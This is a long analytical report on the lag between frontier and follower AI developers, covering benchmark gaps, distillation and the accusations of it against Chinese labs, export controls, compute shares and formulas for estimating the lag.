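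In some of these tests, CAISI used versions of the leaders' models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers do not get these versions, so the lag behind the models they can use may be shorter, at least in cybersecurity, where the safeguards block many requests.

Price also affects the comparison. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens (fragments of text) rather than the same budget. One attempt at a long exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4 Pro. With equal budgets, the cheaper models could make more attempts. A model that is eight months behind may then be good enough for tasks where a customer can easily check the answer. A low price helps much less when each attempt takes days or when errors are hard to notice.

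### Whether the lag on private tests is shrinking

AISI has the clearest evidence that the lag is shrinking. On tests that it runs itself, the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But AISI warned that this trend does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had caught up only with models released before then.

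By October, open-weight models had still not caught up. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so the 2-point difference between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 may not be real.

The lag may have stayed about the same between July and October, even though the October figure of six to seven months is higher, because the two figures were measured differently. Lee and Barry measured how old the matching closed models were on the day they wrote. AISI measured the time between release dates, which leaves out the weeks or months after a follower's release.

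Outside cybersecurity, there is little sign that the lag is shrinking. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew, on both private and public tests. CAISI's figure fell from eight months to about six, but the second figure used different tests and covered a different developer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took the eight-month result as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI itself wrote only that the US frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a steady gap.

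The lag on private tests in 2026 therefore seems to be about six to eight months, though it could be four for short, well-defined tasks. The longer estimate is roughly twice Raschka's figure for December, although the methods and dates differ. A leader that used a safety method that delayed it by four months would fall behind on the public index but probably stay ahead in work that resembles the private tests. It might still lose some customers, because many choose models by public scores or need only routine coding.

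A longer lag would also reduce the number of developers near the frontier. On 1 September 2026, five developers were within six months of it on the ECI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. Moonshot and Alibaba were each about a point or less above the cutoff. If the ECI understates both lags by two months, or a little over 2 points, the count falls to three. Google was also less than a point above the cutoff, but these evaluations mostly cover open-weight and Chinese models, so they provide little evidence on whether public scores also overstate the capabilities of models from Google, xAI or Meta.

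## How followers catch up: copied methods and distillation

The best open-weight models have stayed within about three to eight months of the frontier, although their developers have much less computing power than the leaders. One reason is that followers do not have to discover everything themselves. They can read published research, hire people who have worked at a leading company, or rebuild a method once they know it works. They can also train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. A follower that relies on the leaders like this may slow down when they do. It would then be weaker evidence for the many-developers premise than its benchmark scores suggest.

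Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that each of these channels narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Many followers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and if a new algorithm doubles what everyone gets out of a chip, that tenfold disadvantage remains. The essay considers three strategies for followers: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods can put a follower ahead, though catching up by other means makes it easier to get ahead later.

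### Inventing better methods

Having few chips encourages developers to be efficient. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less computing power. Small developers can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs them less.

But Epoch AI thinks invention may favour the leaders. Testing ideas takes computing power too, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions also help large developers more. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, saves more computing power in larger training runs. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws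 that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models.

### Copying a method that is known to work

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how far outsiders can get with little information. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the details of the architecture or training, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's own paper. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much computing power to train.

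Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch AI's very rough guess for o1. Epoch AI also heard informally that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, copying the method takes rivals much less time than training a model and preparing it for release.

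Followers save effort because they can skip the leader's failed attempts. Suppose five approaches look equally promising and only one works. A leader that tries them in random order will need three tests on average to find it, while a follower that already knows the answer needs only one. Lambert recalled in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, that a Moonshot engineer had explained the company's low costs in a similar way, saying it was only trying to catch up, not to push the frontier.

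Copying methods doesn't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, according to Epoch AI. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they are clearly doing more than copying known methods. Leaders also get ideas from followers, whose papers and open-weight models they can study.

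Staff who change jobs can take knowledge from leading AI companies to followers, or the other way. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that a valuable training secret may fit into a sentence or two, and that researchers often carry such secrets to their next employer. People have moved from OpenAI to the smaller company Mistral, but many academics have moved to the leading companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

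Some knowledge spreads through theft. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, listed three cases:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.
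- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

Stealing a model's trained parameters would help a follower much more than distillation, because the follower would have the leader's full capability at once. Distillation only replaces or shortens some stages of training, and the follower still has to do the rest itself.

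### How distillation works

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of documents to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Post-training usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds.

A stronger model, the teacher, can help train a weaker one, the student, in both phases. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four uses:

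- **Writing data.** The teacher writes tasks, situations and solutions for the student to learn from.
- **Showing its reasoning.** The teacher's step-by-step work shows the student how to reach an answer.
- **Cleaning data.** The teacher removes duplicates, mistakes and poor text from the student's training data.
- **Grading.** The teacher judges the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is useful for tasks with no simple way to check the answer.

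Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition models. It gave the student the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Outsiders usually see only the text a language model produces, and most people now call training on that text "distillation" too. Companies also distill their own models, as Google does when it makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones.

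Distillation saves computing power mainly by replacing trial and error. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one success the model can learn from. If training on a teacher's solutions first raises the success rate to one in ten, about ten attempts are enough. The teacher also runs on its owner's chips, so the follower can use its own chips for other work.

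### What a student model learns

DeepSeek tested how well distillation works as part of its R1 release. It used about 800,000 examples generated by R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller Qwen2.5 models made by Alibaba. Epoch AI compared the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of maths problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
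|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH but very little on GPQA. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so guessing gives 25%. The teacher scored 46.5 points above that and the smallest student only 8.8. The 32-billion-parameter student did much better, but it has nearly as many parameters as R1 uses at any one time.

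The savings in computing power depended just as much on the test. Distilled models matched ordinary ones on GPQA with several times less pre-training compute, and on MATH with at least hundreds of times less. Evidence on broader ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but other improvements also contributed. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to a little over threefold.

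Controlled studies from 2026 also found that the gains vary widely. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on reasoning from three commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The reasoning helped greatly on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, where the student scored 52–55%, compared with 3% when it learned only from questions and answers. It helped little on the harder MATH problems, where the student scored 12–16%, compared with 11%. Before this training, the student scored below 1% on GSM8K, so part of its gain there may have come from learning how to present an answer.

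Distillation can work very well on a single narrow task. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student model was trained on the combined judgements of five commercial models to predict which sentences in a document readers pay attention to. It kept 90% of the five models' combined ability and matched the best of them. A 150-million-parameter student kept 63% of the teachers' advantage over a simple baseline.

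A third study, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same data. It found that reinforcement learning produced the better model in almost all cases. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning was better than either alone, but the study tested this combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. This suggests that distillation gives a follower a better starting point but doesn't remove the need for its own reinforcement learning.

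Imitation also works less well on long tasks. A student model learns mostly from successful attempts, so it gets little practice at recovering from mistakes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this point and adds that distillation can raise benchmark scores without teaching this skill. This could partly explain why followers do worse on long cybersecurity exercises than on short tasks, although narrow training for public benchmarks would have a similar effect.

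### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The last column of the table divides Lambert's estimate of the total, 150 to 400 billion tokens, among the companies in proportion to their number of exchanges.

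| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers | 1.4–3.6 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | 31–82 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools | 118–314 billion |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation of Claude before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

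CNAS argues that this much data, even divided among three companies, far exceeds the estimated 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That is true for Moonshot and MiniMax, but DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, which probably produced less data than R1's fine-tuning set.

DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, despite OpenAI's access restrictions. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts to extract its models' reasoning, but didn't name those responsible.

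Most of this evidence comes from the accusers' own records, which outsiders cannot check. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Still, three companies reported similar activity, and Toner told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Some independent evidence, from comparing the words that different models overuse, suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves.

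Chinese critics mostly object to how Americans have described distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft and a threat to national security. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after a visit to most of China's leading AI companies, including the three accused, objects that many people now blame the whole country for what three of its many companies did.

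Some Western commentators called Anthropic hypocritical. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed a few months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of illegally downloading their books to train its models. These objections are about fairness and don't show how much the followers gained.

### How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation

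Some people who train models think distillation explains little of how followers catch up. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mainly gives a model its first grasp of a skill, and that the large gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed that the first step is optional by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone. Training was less efficient and the model was somewhat odd, but it learned to reason.

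Lambert, who studies post-training, thinks distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He estimates distillation can gain a follower a few months in a specific area. He also points out that researchers have repeatedly failed to improve models simply by using a stronger teacher. The best open dataset for distillation still comes from an old reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

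A teacher could in principle grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, as the technology writer Ben Thompson has suggested. Lambert replies that a large training run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts, so using a leading model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Anthropic's figures support him, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which served several purposes, would have been enough to grade less than 1% of the attempts in such a run. But they could have helped DeepSeek train a cheaper grader of its own.

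The sceptics' case is weaker where followers use a teacher model to write new problems. The Zyphra essay itself says that the hardest part of reinforcement learning is creating varied tasks that a model cannot solve by cheating. Anthropic says that some distillers use Claude for this, producing tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. Distillation then also helps with the stage that the sceptics consider most important.

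By contrast, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) concludes from Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026 that distillation has been essential to the rise of Chinese models. CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into something that didn't work. It also quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". Both arguments show that the companies value distillation, but it could be worth the effort without being their main source of progress.

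The two sides draw opposite conclusions from China's small market for training data. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for solutions and reasoning written by human experts. CNAS thinks China's lack of similar firms suggests its developers depend on American models. The Zyphra essay replies that China has plenty of experts and that its developers use distillation because it is cheaper and easier than managing people. Lambert noticed in April 2026 that Chinese developers bought surprisingly little outside data, but by July he was hearing about new Chinese suppliers. If that market grows quickly, losing access to American models would raise the followers' costs and delay them, but probably wouldn't stop them.

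The amount of distillation also doesn't match the followers' rankings. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but it was not among the eight developers within 10 ECI points of the frontier in either May or September 2026. Alibaba, which Anthropic did not name, was among them both times. This comparison is weak because Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service. But followers can also learn from open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, whose full reasoning anyone can see. If distillation alone were enough, many more developers should have come within 10 points of the frontier.

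Measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would require training the same large model twice, once with distilled data and once without, which CNAS expects to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results can't isolate the effect either. Chinese models do better on science and software problems than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that those skills are easier to distil or that Chinese developers consider them more useful. The evidence best fits Toner's view that distillation helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow so quickly.

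### Countermeasures and government action

Anthropic has built systems to detect distillation, tightened its account checks and begun sharing technical evidence with other AI companies. It is also working to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. According to Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation. Many American developers also hide their models' full reasoning, which makes distillation more expensive without raising the cost of normal use. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent distillation, though. In *The Distillation Game*, even summaries of the reasoning helped the student model.

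Stricter controls also affect legitimate customers, because detection systems sometimes flag ordinary use. Toner warned that focusing too much on distillation could make American companies less competitive and divert resources from countering other threats, such as hacking.

The US government began to act in April 2026, when a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by foreign organisations, mostly in China, and announced steps to help American companies defend themselves. According to the security association ASIS, the memo's author, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation lets foreign companies sell products that seem to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government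 to identify and punish those responsible. Just Security proposed going further in stages, from export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to full financial sanctions. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the Trump administration made new threats amid accusations of intellectual property theft after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July.

Penalties work only if someone detects the distillation. In the economic model of *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a large enough fine deters it completely when detection is reliable, but the fine has to be larger when detection is unreliable. If distillation is worth $50 million to a follower and the authorities catch one case in ten, the fine must exceed $500 million to deter it. Collecting that from a company in another country may be impossible. ASIS also cites a House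 committee report that found Chinese companies had kept their access to American models after the developers tightened controls.

There is little sign so far that these measures have widened the gap. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the crackdown on distillation. A week later, the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, was only 93 days behind on the Progress Index. Its developers may have collected the data for it months earlier, so any effect could appear later.

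### What would happen if the leaders slowed down

For a leader considering a delay, the present lag matters less than how it would change afterwards. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this argument in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, which considers a slowdown agreed among American companies without China. They divide Chinese capability into a part built on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. They pay most attention to distillation, because it may contribute a lot and seems comparatively easy to prevent.

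The US-derived part has several sources, and a slowdown by the leaders would affect some more than others. The sources in the table come from tilmanr and Schaeffer's list, and the likely effects are inferred from how each source works.

| Source | Likely effect of a slowdown by the leaders |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | None, unless enforcement improves |
| Distillation | Continues until followers match the models they can use |
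| Training tasks bought from American suppliers | Continues while suppliers are willing to sell |
| Espionage and returning staff | Existing secrets still spread, but there are fewer new ones |
| Using American models to speed up research | Continues, but the models improve more slowly |

Most of these sources would keep helping followers during a pause. A developer six months behind could go on learning from the leader's current models and methods, and would run short of things to copy only as it approached the leader's level. Dependence on the leader therefore hinders overtaking more than catching up. If half of a follower's progress is borrowed, the simple formula for using up a lead allows a delay of 12 months instead of six, but that assumes the borrowed half stops as soon as the leader does. In practice, the follower might catch up after little more than six months and then continue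 at about half speed.

The leaders could make this period longer by withholding their best models as well as by slowing down. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 offers a rough test. Followers knew such a model was possible, but they could not openly use one of similar ability until Claude Fable 5 came out in June. An open-weight model reached that level about seven months after the restricted release and five months after the public one. Five months is close to the time open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, which fits the idea that followers need access to a model to copy it quickly. But this is only one case, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance that might have taken longer to match anyway.

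Views on a slowdown also depend on which advantages people expect to last. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead in research "functionally illusory" if China can distil or steal its way to the same level overnight, but argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has much more computing power. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) also rejects the claim that slowing down would let China win, arguing that it is based on a misjudgment of Chinese capabilities. If both are right, better protection against copying would give the leaders more time, but how far a follower could go on its own would depend mainly on its computing power.

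## Computing power as a barrier to entry

Once a follower has nothing left to copy, it has to rely on its own chips, and the leaders have far more of them. Five American developers probably used a little under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A newcomer could still afford to train one model near the frontier, but it would struggle to pay for the experiments before the final training run and the chips to serve customers afterwards. Yet some followers with perhaps a tenth of a leader's computing power are less than a year behind, a much smaller gap than a simple calculation would suggest.

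### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of all the chips, including rented ones, that each of the five developers uses for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. The last column is based on an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

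| Developer | Central estimate, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The order of the first four is uncertain. OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, but the others have published less. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic is based mainly on a memo by OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Reported spending suggests a wider gap, since Anthropic paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025 and OpenAI paid $16.3 billion. Google and Meta own more chips than OpenAI uses, but they need many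 of them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. DeepMind's share of Google's chips could be between a third and two thirds.

All these fleets are growing fast. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company planned to spend around $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the total for the first half of the year given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

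The three developers at the top of the table are the only ones that have led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since GPT-4. Below them, computing power is a poor guide to rank. In September 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored above the best models from Meta and xAI, although Epoch AI (2026) believes both companies were among the five developers with the most computing power. A developer may need a lot of computing power to lead, but having it isn't enough.

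### Whether newcomers can get the rest

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The combined share depends on how long buyers take to install their chips. The central estimates in the table add up to 38% of the total if installation takes three months, and to about half if it takes six, because only about 12 million H100-equivalents would then have been running.

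That left nearly 10 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running, enough in theory for 16 more developers the size of xAI. Renting a fleet like xAI's would cost $7 billion to $9 billion a year at 2025 long-term contract prices of about $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for each H100-equivalent.

But these chips are already in use. Smaller AI developers use some of them, and others are used to run open-weight models, recommend videos and advertisements, generate images, or do research in biology and robotics. Long-term contracts tie up much of the capacity, so a newcomer would have to outbid the current users. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that supply fell short of demand even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion during the year.

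The leading developers can more easily outbid others for computing power. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This was expensive even for Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames chips rented at short notice for the company's return to an operating loss. A start-up without Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue could hardly afford such a deal.

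The deal also shows that a company may have enough chips to compete but prefer to rent them to a competitor. The most plausible newcomers are companies that already own large fleets of chips, especially Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI does not know how much computing power either uses for its own models. Amazon is already a follower, since its Ergo model, released in December 2026, was about six months behind the frontier.

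The room for newcomers may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, because the two companies could run out of money or suppliers first.

### What a frontier model costs

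Leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they use to train their best models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixteenth as much.

An H100 running at 30% of its maximum 16-bit speed performs about 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training GPT-5 would take some 62 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $125 million, compared with about $7.5 million for V3.2. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 15 times the size of GPT-5's, would cost nearly $2 billion.

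Many companies and most governments could pay $125 million, but that covers only the final training run. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research and training, more than 60 times as much, and about the same amount on computing to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments.

Owning a data centre takes much more money upfront. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has over $895 billion in commitments, mostly for infrastructure, with about half due before the end of 2030.

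The cost of entry depends on the newcomer's goal. Matching a year-old model once, using known methods, might cost a few hundred million dollars, including some failed attempts. Staying within a few months of the frontier costs billions of dollars every year, and the amount keeps rising.

### How much the followers spend

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compared these with press reports about Anthropic's finances. The table shows monthly averages because the accounts cover different periods.

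| Developer and period | Research and training, per month | Serving customers, per month | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $342 million | $225 million | 60% |
| Zhipu AI, January–June 2025 | $31 million | $1.5 million | 95% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $16 million | $4 million | 79% |

Anthropic spent about 11 times as much in total as Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, but only about seven times as much on research and training, because the two followers had few customers to serve. Its research and training spending was 11 times that of Zhipu AI alone and 22 times that of MiniMax alone. These ratios are slightly too high because Anthropic's average includes the end of 2025, when everyone was probably spending more.

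Having few customers also means little revenue. Zhipu AI earned $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $183 million on computing for research and training. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Investors, or a profitable parent company such as Alibaba, have to cover the costs that revenue does not. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guessed that the gap in computing power between Chinese and American developers had not changed much so far but could widen in the next few years. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap in AI between the two countries may already be widening.

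### Chinese chips and export controls

Chinese developers also have trouble buying the chips they can afford, because US export controls restrict sales of the best ones. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes its own, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres that use them. It reached about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, which is roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity and the same as the world's largest site had two years earlier. Horinger also gets about half as much computing from each megawatt as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025.

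Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in about a month, if Huawei's chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's and were used for nothing else. Export controls therefore leave a Chinese company able to train a model of that size, but limit how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. China also has large sites besides Horinger, such as Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

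Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. This memory is a scarce component of AI chips. Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia will produce around 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Huawei's chips also have weaker software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

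A change in US export policy could lower this barrier much faster than Huawei can. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That many H200s would have 1.7 times the computing power of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. They would give two or three Chinese developers each as many chips as Anthropic had then, so any count of potential frontier developers depends on an assumption about export policy. Smuggling and renting chips abroad also weaken the controls, though outsiders can't measure well by how much.

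### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the leaders' advantage

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year as chips improve and researchers find better methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget buys higher performance, which also helps the developers with the most money.

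In this model, a developer that invests *i* dollars gets a computing budget of *f*ₕ(*i*) operations and an AI system with performance *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). The function *f*ₕ depends on the price of chips, and *f*ₐ depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both functions rise over time, so every developer's performance improves, and the developer that invests most continues to have the best-performing system.

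Suppose three developers use 100, 10 and 1 units of computing power a year, and a dangerous capability at first requires 300. If efficiency triples every year, the largest developer reaches the capability after one year, the middle one after 3.1 years and the smallest after 5.2. By the time the middle developer reaches it, the largest can train a model with ten times as much computing power as the capability then requires.

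The access effect can be very strong. The cost of training a model to recognise 93% of the images in a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If GPT-5's final training run cost $125 million, an equally capable model would cost about $14 million to train two years later with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and just over $1 million with a tenfold yearly gain. High costs therefore keep a given capability scarce for only a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments could probably no longer control dangerous AI by monitoring chips if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train it.

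The performance effect matters more for the selection argument, because a leader competes mainly with the developers that have the best systems. Pilz and colleagues describe an exception, a performance ceiling, where better models stop being noticeably more useful for some task. The leaders then gain nothing from further progress on that task, and smaller developers catch up. Many companies could then sell equally good models for it, and even a small alignment tax could make a developer lose its customers. In contests such as stock trading, by contrast, a slightly better model can win most of the profit.

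The basic model assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers have widened their advantage by increasing their spending faster than others, keeping more of their methods secret than they used to, and in some cases designing their own chips.

### Why followers are closer than their computing power suggests

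By the same reasoning, if the leader has *k* times the follower's computing power, and the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *A* each year, the follower should need ln *k* / ln *A* years to reach the leader's present level. If *k* is 10 and *A* is 3, the lag is 2.1 years. Measured lags for the best open-weight models are mostly three to eight months.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the formula's assumption that the follower's computing power stays the same while it catches up. If every developer's computing power grows by a factor of *G* each year, the lag is ln *k* / ln(*AG*). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. With *G* at 5, the expected lag falls from 25 months to 10.

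The efficiency gain of 3 may also be too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that several well-known estimates fall between about three and four, but that others differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is the newest overall estimate that includes the later stages of training, where reasoning models improve most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) lists a rate of 3.22, but that rate describes the falling price of running models, not training them.

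| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Expected lag, computing power constant | Expected lag, computing power growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 59 months | 13 months |
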